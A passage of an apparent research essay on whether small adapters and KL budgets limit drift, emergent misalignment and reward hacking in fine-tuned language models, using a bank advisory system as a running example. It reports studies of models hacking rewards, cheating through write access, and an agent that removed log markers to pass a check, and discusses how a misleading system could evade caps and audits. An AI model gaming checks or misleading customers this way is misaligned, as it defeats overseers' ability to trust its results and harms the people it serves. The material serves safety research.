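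KL divergence is the most direct measure, but it is averaged over prompts, so it can be small even when behaviour changes completely on rare prompts. If the probability of some action rises from 1 to 99 per cent on one prompt in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is about 4.5 on that prompt but only 0.00045 on average.

KL divergence also depends on which model's answers are used for the average. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model write a certain text in 1 per cent of its answers, up from one in a billion. The KL divergence is about 0.15 when averaged over the new model's answers, but only 0.01 when averaged over the old model's, because the old model almost never writes that text.

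### Forgetting and KL divergence

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested several of these measures as predictors of forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model trains on a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. They used both SFT and RL for each task, with pass/fail rewards and no KL penalty in the RL runs.

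Learning more usually means forgetting more, so comparing one SFT run with one RL run could be misleading. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. They measured forgetting in the language models with six benchmarks unrelated to the training task, covering skills such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. RL models kept nearly all of their earlier performance as they learned. SFT models lost much more, especially when learning mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks.

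To find out why, the researchers moved to a network small enough to train hundreds of times. They trained it to label handwritten digits as even or odd and measured how well it still recognised pictures of clothing. They then fitted a curve relating forgetting to each measure of change.

| Measure of change | R² (1 is a perfect fit) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the old model's outputs | 0.96 |
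| KL divergence, averaged over the new model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Length of the update, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Most that the update can stretch an input | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Sparsity and rank couldn't explain the difference between RL and SFT, because the sparsity came from bf16 rounding and every method produced full-rank updates. These results don't show whether an adapter with a limited rank would forget less, since there were no low-rank updates to compare.

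KL divergence was a weaker predictor of forgetting in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit. Some models with a larger KL divergence forgot less than others with a smaller one.

RL's advantage seems to come from training on the model's own answers. In the chemistry task, reinforcing only the correct answers worked much like GRPO, even without negative examples. A method that used correct and incorrect answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT. In the small network, SFT on labels chosen to minimise KL divergence caused even less forgetting than RL.

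Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. The closest model that always answers correctly drops the wrong answers and multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1/p. Its divergence from the original is

D_KL(π_new ‖ π_old) = log₂(1/p)

in bits. A model that is right half the time has to move 1 bit, and one that is right once in a thousand attempts has to move about 10. Under simplifying assumptions that real networks don't satisfy, they prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest successful model. The proof averages over the new model's outputs. Averaging over the old model's outputs, which predicted forgetting slightly better, gives an infinite divergence once wrong answers have zero probability.

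This preference for nearby solutions applies to shortcuts as well as honest solutions. If a model already uses a shortcut in 10 per cent of its answers and the checker always accepts it, a model that always uses the shortcut is 3.3 bits away. RL may therefore teach a model to cheat while preserving most of what it knows.

### Does a lower rank keep the model closer to its starting point?

Rank could still limit drift in practice if training never makes the adapter very large. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*. They trained Gemma, Llama and Qwen models (1 billion to 3 billion weights) on GSM8K for 300 steps each, using adapters of rank 4 to 128.

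KL divergence from the starting model grew with rank in all three families, and was about ten times higher at ranks of 64 and above than at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy hardly depended on rank. Without a KL penalty, the Qwen model scored between 63.4 and 67.6 per cent on MATH-500, with the highest score at rank 4.

They also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on the Gemma model. The adapter stayed closer to the starting model, with a KL divergence about ten times lower whether or not they used a penalty. Its reward was also higher, at just under 4.0 in both cases, while the reward in full fine-tuning was 3.0 with the penalty and fell to zero without it.

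This is encouraging, but the runs were short and used one random seed and one learning rate. LoRA usually needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, so the shared rate may have been low for the adapter but high enough to make the full model unstable. The adapter's scaling factor, α, could also matter, because larger adapters would have taken larger steps if α rose in proportion to the rank. It would be fairer to compare ranks at the same reward, using the best learning rate for each.

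Rottman and colleagues also derive an upper bound on KL divergence for a network with one layer. The part that depends on the adapter's rank r is

(2√r + √d_in + √d_out)²

where d_in and d_out are the dimensions of the weight matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, this grows by only about 30 per cent between rank 4 and rank 128. The bound also contains an exponential of this term, which can grow much faster, but the approximation behind the bound fails when the outputs have moved that far. The learning rate, number of steps and maximum gradient also appear in the bound, and they are what stop the adapter from growing without limit.

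### Broad misalignment from a small adapter

The clearest evidence that a small update can change behaviour a great deal comes from supervised fine-tuning, not RL. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on code with hidden security flaws could make it give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with a single rank-one adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

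In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the single-adapter experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a dataset of risky financial advice. An adapter on one 5,120-by-5,120 matrix has 10,240 parameters, fewer than one for every million of the model's weights. They asked the trained model eight harmless questions, 50 times each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

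The adapter produced misaligned answers soon after training began. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to fix the misalignment and protect the model against further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, further training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the adapter rank when training Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code. They put adapters on all the model's linear layers and scored 800 answers at each rank by nearly the same rules.

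| Adapter rank | Misaligned share of all answers (%) | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 15.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| 32 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 64 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

The rank-one adapter, the smallest, had the largest effect on unrelated questions. Full SFT on the same code produced only 0.3 per cent misaligned answers, although it moved the model's internal activations further (about 154 units, against 88 for the rank-one adapter). Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn the narrow coding habit separately, so training uses a general tendency towards harmful behaviour that the model already has.

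The effect of rank depends on the model and the data. The same experiment on models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights produced at most about 2 per cent misaligned answers at any rank. When the training data was openly harmful medical advice, full SFT of the 32-billion-weight model produced about 22 per cent misaligned answers. Low rank is therefore not dangerous in general, but rank is a poor safety limit by itself.

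### Reward hacking with a few directions

Emergent misalignment can also follow from RL. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which it appeared after a model learned to hack its rewards.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* comes close to testing how rank affects reward hacking, although it limits the gradient instead of using adapters. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that could earn rewards without a real solution. Before RL, they ran a few steps of SFT on clean examples and found the strongest output directions of the resulting update. During RL, they replaced each gradient G with

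G′ = UΛUᵀG

where the columns of U are the chosen directions and Λ gives more weight to the stronger ones. They tried 1, 5 and 10 directions. The table shows the reward on problems without the loophole.

| Training | Highest reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
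| 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary RL, the model learned to exploit the loophole within about 50 steps. It went about 200 steps without exploiting it in the runs with 5 and 10 directions, and all 400 steps in the run with one direction. The table covers two passes, which probably took about 190 steps, so it doesn't show what happened later with the larger sets of directions.

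A rank-one adapter might not be equally safe. The researchers chose the directions from clean examples, whereas an ordinary adapter's directions change during training, so it could learn the loophole. A control with random directions would show how much of the delay came from the clean examples and how much from having so few directions. The optimizer could matter too, because Adam can move the update away from the chosen directions.

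The more common defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead argues for a limit on the occupancy measure, which is how often a system enters each situation and takes each action there. The two limits are equivalent when a model writes one answer and stops, but can differ for an agent that takes many steps. An agent might change one decision, such as whether to open a file of passwords, and then behave normally in situations it would never otherwise have reached.

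### Selecting old abilities or learning new ones?

The usual explanation for why small updates, including the 13-parameter adapters, can change behaviour so much is that they select behaviour the pretrained model can already produce.

Nadaf (2026) tested this idea on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Comparing the activations gave four main directions for each of four subjects, and these directions overlapped heavily across subjects.

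Removing the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the model before fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 per cent misaligned answers, which is good evidence that the model could already produce the behaviour. The removal experiment is weaker evidence that fine-tuning works through these directions, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

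*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Li and colleagues found more harmful answers on prompts that resembled the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between harmfulness and distance from that data. Asking a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average, although the content stayed the same. Fine-tuning therefore does not simply switch on one general "evil persona". If it selects existing behaviour, the training data strongly influences which behaviour it selects and where that behaviour appears.

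In mathematics, part of the evidence for selection comes from letting models try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Akgül and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that RL-trained models did better than models without RL when given one attempt, but worse when given many. RL had made some solutions more reliable without increasing the number of problems the model could solve. Some of the rare successes may be lucky guesses, though, because checking only the final answer doesn't distinguish a guess from a sound solution.

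Akgül and colleagues also built a method called ReasonMaxxer, which improves a model without repeated rounds of RL. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the method keeps only problems with both right and wrong answers. It then trains the model at the tokens where it was most uncertain, favouring choices from correct answers over choices from wrong ones. The researchers report that it matched or exceeded full RL on six mathematics benchmarks, using tens of problems and a few minutes on one graphics card. A model that improves this much from a few hundred of its own early answers probably already had most of the ability it needed.

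Selection can still produce something new. RL mostly promotes tokens that the untrained model already ranked highly, but it may combine them in a sequence that the untrained model would almost never have written. Suppose RL changes 20 tokens in a 1,000-token solution, and the untrained model gave each of the new choices a probability of 20 per cent. It would have made all 20 choices about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. This doesn't mean the problem was out of reach, because other correct solutions may have been more likely. But for an agent the whole plan matters, and a long plan made of familiar steps can be new in practice.

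The distinction between selection and learning is therefore partly a matter of degree. By one measure, selecting behaviour that the model produces with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so behaviour that appears once in a million attempts takes about 20 bits. Controlled experiments that Akgül and colleagues cite found genuine gains from RL only on problems that were difficult for the model but within reach. A small adapter may be unable to teach a lot of new knowledge, but that limit offers little protection against harmful behaviour that the model can already produce.

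### Are small adapters easier to inspect?

In a rank-one adapter, a · x is a single number for each token that determines how strongly the adapter acts, and b is the direction in which it pushes the output. A researcher can run the model on many texts, collect those with the highest values of a · x, and look for what they share. This is much easier than studying billions of changed weights. But putting a rank-one adapter on every matrix of Qwen2.5-7B gives 196 such numbers per token, and changes in early layers alter the inputs to later ones.

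Drake and Eberstadt looked for signs of misalignment in the weights of rank-32 adapters. They computed a "persona" direction by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones, then measured how much of each weight update lay along this direction, compared with a random update of the same length. The ratio was 3.7 for the adapter trained on insecure code, 1.7 for an adapter trained on secure code, and about 1.4 for full SFT on either kind of code. Full SFT on insecure code caused almost no broad misalignment, so this comparison doesn't show whether a harmful full-rank update would be harder to recognise.

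A misalignment direction found in one model may not detect misalignment in another. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets had similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from Olmo models trained on medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between the directions from models trained on medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made its answers more harmful.

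Watching the adapter during training may not help much either. Turner and colleagues saw its vectors change direction abruptly as misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw a similar change around step 200 of their first training phase, but the rate of misaligned answers didn't change at that point.

Suppressing a direction can make a model more misaligned, even when researchers have found the right one. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction while training it on harmful medical advice, its misaligned answers rose from about 24 to 50 per cent. Nadaf removed several directions and found the opposite effect, but the model, training method and intervention all differed.

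In these SFT experiments, the researchers knew what the training examples contained and what kind of misbehaviour to look for. With an adapter from RL, a developer may not know which shortcut the reward favoured. They would have to infer the shortcut from the texts that activate the adapter, then strengthen or weaken the adapter and check whether the suspected behaviour changes.

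## Would limiting tuning capacity limit an outer optimization loop?

Suppose a bank gives automated savings advice through a chain of AI services, with separate services to read the customer's question, look up the accounts, draft options, check them against the rules and write the reply. The bank adds an outer loop that tunes all the services together to raise one score, the amount of money customers move into its products. If customers move more money when the reply leaves out the fees, the loop will favour replies that leave them out. It will also favour drafts that set one attractive option beside two poor ones, and a rule checker that lets such drafts through. The chain as a whole may come to act as a single optimizer that misleads customers, even though no service contains a plan to do so.

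One possible safeguard is to limit how much the loop can change the model, since tiny adapters keep much of the benefit of RL in mathematics. Whether that would make the bank's system safer depends on how much tuning capacity it takes to learn the misleading habits.

### How separate services can act as one optimizer

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI could consist of many services with bounded tasks, and that developers would have little reason to build a single agent with wide-ranging goals. He saw no reason for such services to merge naturally into one agent. Some could compete for the same task or criticise one another's proposals, and a service that works as a fixed function, like a translator, can't negotiate with other services.

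He also expected strong optimization to make services safer. Just as a race car has no room for a busload of passengers, an efficient translation system has no spare capacity for planning routes. This argument holds only if the task is limited in space, time and scope, and the score penalizes resource use and side effects. The bank's score has no natural limit and does not fall when a customer is misled.

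Tuning the whole chain on one score also makes the services' roles less distinct. With a policy gradient, every service that took part in an episode can receive the same advantage, just as every token of an answer does. When a customer moves money, training reinforces the behavior of both the account reader and the reply writer, and each service adapts to how the others behave. Drexler notes that end-to-end RL tends to produce black boxes, whose learned parts don't correspond to tasks that a developer could test separately.

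Drexler thought developers would still prefer distinct components, partly because training one system on conversation, driving and AI research together looked unpromising. Language models have weakened that argument, since a single pretrained model can now converse, write programs and plan, and projects such as ProRL train one model on several kinds of task. Drexler did accept that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and called for more study of when this happens.

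Drexler's discussion of AI advisers shows how much the choice of score matters. Suppose a savings plan is worth £200 to anyone who adopts it, and half of customers accept an honest description while 90 per cent accept a misleading one. An adviser scored on results averages £100 per customer with the honest description and £180 with the misleading one. Drexler proposes scoring the advice by its value if the customer accepts it. Both descriptions then score £200, so the adviser gains nothing by deceiving customers.

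The remedy is harder to apply when customers differ. A bank can measure the benefit only for those who accepted, so an adviser could raise the average by discouraging customers who would gain less. Drexler adds that competition between advisers may reward appealing advice over good advice, no matter how each developer scores its own system.

### The case for a cap

In its strongest form, the proposal restricts the loop in several ways at once:

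- training can change only a tiny adapter, for example one with 13 numbers
- developers fix the number of scored episodes in advance
- training stops when the KL divergence from the original model reaches a set budget.

Limiting tuning capacity might reduce performance only modestly. Morris and colleagues achieved 87 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning on one 7-billion-parameter model using only 196 trained parameters.

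Learning theory offers an argument that a small adapter has less room to fit flaws in the score. An adapter with b bits of storage has at most 2ᵇ settings. If those settings are fixed before training and the N training problems are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's average score on the training problems and its average on new ones is at most

√((b ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2N)

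for every setting at once. The 13-number adapter stores at most 208 bits. With the 7,500 problems of GSM8K and δ = 0.05, the gap can't exceed about 10 percentage points. A rank-one adapter with 3 million numbers has 48 million bits, and the formula then gives a limit far above 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 75 of the 7,500 problems. Just identifying which 75 are wrong takes about 600 bits, so the 13-number adapter can't memorise them unless they have some feature in common. A large adapter could learn every wrong answer and score higher by doing so.

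But the formula compares scores from the same checker. If the checker rewards something bad on every problem, the adapter can learn it as a general rule, such as "leave out the fees", and the high score will carry over to new problems. A cap on bits can therefore protect against scattered errors in a score, but the error in the bank's case is consistent.

### Weights, prompts and selection

An outer loop can also adjust prompts, tools and code, or try many versions of a system and keep the best. Counting bits puts these channels on one scale. For a prompt, the maximum is the number of tokens times the logarithm of the vocabulary size:

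2,000 × log₂ 128,000 ≈ 34,000 bits

| What the loop can adjust | Most it can store (bits) | Limit on the gap with 7,500 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among 1,024 fixed variants | 10 | 2.7 points |
| 13-number adapter | 208 | 10 points |
| 2,000-token prompt | 34,000 | none |
| Rank-one adapter on Llama-3.1-8B | 48 million | none |
| All weights of an 8-billion-weight model | 128 billion | none |

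A cap on the weights alone would leave the prompt open as a channel with 163 times the capacity of the 13-number adapter. Most possible prompts are gibberish, so the practical difference is smaller. At about 3 bits per token, Ord's estimate of the information a token adds in most of pretraining, a 2,000-token prompt in ordinary language would hold 6,000 bits, still 29 times the adapter's limit. However, a reviewer can read a prompt, so an instruction to leave out fees is much easier to notice there than in 13 numbers.

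Prompt optimization already competes with RL. In 2025, Agrawal and colleagues introduced GEPA, in which a language model reads records of earlier attempts and rewrites the system's prompts. They reported that it beat GRPO by up to 20 per cent while using up to 35 times fewer episodes. The limit of one bit per pass/fail episode doesn't restrict GEPA in the same way, because its language model also reads error messages and other feedback.

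Other loops search over the program around the model. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, from 2024, Hu, Lu and Clune had a language model write the code for new agents, test them and build on the best. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code while the language model's weights stay frozen. In one experiment, the researchers scored versions of the agent on whether they had stopped making up results for tools they never ran. One version got a high score by removing the log markers that the check relied on, and even a cap of zero bits on weight updates would not have prevented this, because the weights were already frozen.

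*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) directly compares training a model's weights with improving its harness, the program that surrounds the model and controls what it sees and which tools it can use. As the title indicates, improving the harness eventually stops helping, and the paper examines when to start training the weights. A developer who capped weight training would lose whatever gains harness improvements can't provide.

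The number of scored tasks matters as much as the number of bits. The paper uses 48 development tasks. With so few, the learning-theory formula implies that even choosing among 1,024 fixed harnesses could produce a 33-point gap between the development score and performance on new tasks.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Selection can change behaviour without training anything. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores never tie, the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary answers is

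D_KL = log₂ n − ((n − 1)/n) · log₂ e

in bits. The derivation is short. Rank all possible answers from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by nuⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 answers must all rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the formula.

| Answers sampled | Most bits used by the choice | KL divergence (bits) |
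|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.56 |

Ties make the divergence smaller. With a pass/fail checker and a model that is right half the time, the divergence never exceeds 1 bit, no matter how many answers the model writes.

A few bits of selection can have a large effect. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the score and always gets the top mark. The highest-scoring of 1,024 answers will then exploit the flaw 64 per cent of the time. Choosing one variant of a whole system works the same way, except that the bank chooses once and then uses that variant for every customer.

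If a loop generates 1,024 new variants from each winner, each round provides up to 10 bits of selection. Over 21 rounds, that is up to 210 bits, slightly more than the 13-number adapter can store.

### What a KL budget can promise

A KL budget has an advantage over a cap on bits because it limits how common a behaviour can become. If a model showed some behaviour at rate q before training and shows it at rate P afterwards, a budget of K bits requires

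P log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q)) ≤ K

where K is the divergence averaged over the new model's outputs. This holds for any change to the model, whether it comes from an adapter, a new prompt or selection. One bit is enough to take a model from solving half of its problems to solving all of them, so it is a reasonable budget to try.

| Rate of a shortcut before training | Highest possible rate with a 1-bit budget |
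|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% |
| 1 in 10 | 58% |

The budget is most useful against behaviour that the original model almost never shows. It is much less useful against shortcuts that are already fairly common. Even 7 per cent could be disastrous for some actions.

Cheating can also rise within a small KL budget. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a benchmark of reward hacking with tools in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero, its RL-trained relative, did so in 13.9 per cent. By the formula, a change of that size needs at least 0.45 bits of KL divergence, and a budget of 1 bit would have allowed a rate of 24 per cent. The survey treats the comparison as only suggestive because the two models differ in more than RL.

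### What happens when a loop pushes on a flawed score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for the true goal, because human judgements are expensive, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized language models against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one. Scores from the large model rose at first and later fell, while scores from the smaller models kept rising.

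For best-of-n sampling, they fitted the change in the true score with

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. Since KL divergence is the square of d, four times the best amount of optimization wipes out the entire gain. The peak gives a reason to have a budget, but a developer can't find it by watching the score that the loop is raising.

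Limiting the adapter doesn't remove the problem of over-optimization. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports training a chat model with LoRA and PPO. Reward rose linearly with the square root of KL divergence, then levelled off or fell when the divergence became large, which the researchers regard as a sign of over-optimization.

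LoRA may have reduced the damage in those experiments. On FActScore, which measures the share of factual claims in an answer that are correct, the LoRA model scored 39.4 per cent and a fully trained model 34.5. Both models were less accurate than before RL. Removing the KL penalty from the LoRA run lowered its score by only 1 point. But the fully trained model was another group's release, so the difference between the two models may not come from LoRA.

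More recent experiments include loopholes on purpose. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models on programming problems in an environment that gave them write access they could exploit. Without a countermeasure, Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9 per cent of cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 78.9 per cent. Both models solved fewer than 2 per cent of LeetCode problems on the first attempt.

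The most effective countermeasure changed the training signal by reducing the advantage of answers that showed signs of the shortcut, so the shortcut was reinforced less. Suppressing the shortcut only while the model wrote its answers worked less well, and the researchers suggest that the model learned to get around the blocked direction during training. A larger system could get around a cap on one of its channels in the same way.

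A KL penalty can also reduce reward hacking. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds a reverse-KL penalty, averaged over the trained model's own outputs, in a method called PPR. With the smallest penalty, reward hacking fell from 41.8–54.7 per cent to at most 0.7 per cent on all test prompts but one, labelled "Pro-hack", where it was 7.6 per cent. The Pro-hack rate fell further as the penalty grew, though larger penalties mainly reduced accuracy.

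That is encouraging for the KL part of the proposal, but a penalty does not set a fixed limit on KL, and the right strength probably varies. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that a weak KL penalty failed to prevent reward hacking in ordinary RL.

### Has anyone tested a capacity cap?

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model against the same flawed reward with adapters of different capacities and compared reward hacking at equal real performance. The claim that capping an adapter's capacity in bits would limit reward hacking is therefore an inference.

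*Directional Alignment* comes closest to testing this. It restricts RL gradients to a few directions taken from clean examples. It also tested two methods that don't select particular directions. One penalised large or unstable gradients, and the other, SAM, steered training towards solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights. On problems without the loophole, models trained with these two methods earned rewards of 0.39 and 0.44 after one pass through the data, better than ordinary RL. After two passes their rewards had also fallen to zero, while those of the models restricted to clean directions did not collapse.

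The directions available to training seem to have mattered more than the size or instability of its steps. An ordinary small adapter isn't restricted to clean directions, so this preliminary result from a workshop paper is better evidence for restricting training to trusted directions than for only capping its capacity.

### Few bits may be enough to cause harm

The strongest objection to a cap on bits is that harmful behaviour can take few bits to select. Even 208 bits are plenty to select a habit the model already has, and rank-one adapters have made models broadly misaligned.

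Limiting the number of episodes gives some protection, because a loop can't reinforce behaviour that it never samples. Morris and colleagues used 90,000 episodes on GSM8K. In a run of that length, a model that exploits a flaw once in a million episodes has about a 9 per cent chance of doing so at all, while one that exploits a flaw once in 1,000 episodes will do so about 90 times. The protection also weakens if the score gives partial credit for steps towards the exploit, since training can then make a rare behaviour common in stages.

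A related objection is that the ability to do harm comes from the pretrained model. In his argument about race cars, Drexler assumes that each component has only the skills its task requires. A reply writer built on a general language model can already flatter, pressure and deceive, and capping the adapter does not remove those abilities. If larger models need fewer trained parameters, a cap that restricts today's model may not restrict its successor.

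Drexler's work contains a better remedy for this than a cap on tuning. Developers can control what information passes between services, and a service can't use information it never receives. The bank could keep a customer's spending history from the service that writes the reply. That service might still be manipulative, but it would have less to work with. The bank could also use a smaller model for tasks that don't need a general one, though it might lose useful abilities too.

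### Small budgets add up

Suppose a company runs 50 services, each with a 208-bit adapter. Together, the adapters can store 10,400 bits. If the company retrains them every month and merges each one into the weights, the total over two years could reach about 250,000 bits, even though each adapter meets the limit. Thinking Machines points out that one server can hold many adapters in memory and use several in the same batch. The loop can then also tune which adapter to load for each customer.

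If developers apply the limit to the whole system and discard the old adapter before training a new one, the total stays at 10,400 bits however often they retrain. With a KL budget, if developers keep replacing the reference model, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers did, a system could stay within its budget at each stage while drifting a long way overall. Measuring every version against the original model avoids this problem.

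An information budget for the whole system also has to include prompts, stored notes, code and rounds of selection. This is possible in principle, because a developer can log every trial and every change they keep. But someone has to decide what counts as a trial. An engineer who looks at 20 failed versions and designs a new one has passed information from the tests into the system, and nobody can say exactly how many bits.

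### Would a small adapter be easier to audit?

An auditor can test 13 numbers one at a time, which would be impossible with 8 billion. Testing five settings of each number while holding the others fixed takes only 65 versions of the model. Testing every combination would take about 1.2 billion versions, so the auditor could miss interactions between the numbers. A number's value also doesn't explain its effect on the model.

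An adapter's nominal size can also be a poor guide to how many directions its updates use. Kazakov and Javat found that in the high-rank runs that collapsed, most of the updates' energy was in a small fraction of the available directions. An auditor who looked only for updates that use many directions would have missed these failures.

Auditing behaviour is more reliable if the tests include situations in which cheating would be rewarded. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports on reward hacking state whether the model could inspect the tests or the scoring code, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persisted after they closed the loophole. The bank could use the last of these checks too, by requiring every reply to list the fees and then testing whether the system plays them down in some other way.

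### What a cap would cost on harder tasks

Small adapters don't always keep most of the gain. They fell well short of full training on one of the mathematics models and on logic puzzles.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* compares low-rank adapters with full training on planning tasks. With rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices alone, a 4-billion-parameter model kept 27 and 39 per cent of the gain from full training on the paper's two scores. Adding adapters to the feed-forward matrices raised these shares to 90 and 73 per cent. On a 9-billion-parameter model, ranks of 16, 32 and 64 gave similar results. Where the adapters are placed may matter more than their rank, so a cap that restricts them to the wrong matrices could lose most of the benefit without making the system any safer.

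A developer could start with a very small adapter and enlarge it only while an independent measure of real performance keeps improving. For the bank, that measure might be customer satisfaction a year later, as long as the loop has no access to it. Choosing the adapter's size this way uses a few bits from the independent measure, so the measure can't stay independent forever.

Competition would push banks to loosen any such limit, since the bank with the loosest cap might sell the most. A small adapter might also restrict tuning less than expected. In supervised fine-tuning, Thinking Machines found that an adapter short of capacity learns less efficiently, but its loss doesn't stop at a fixed floor. If RL behaves the same way, a developer could recover part of the lost gain by training for longer, and the limits on episodes and KL divergence would have to restrict tuning in place of the small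 adapter.
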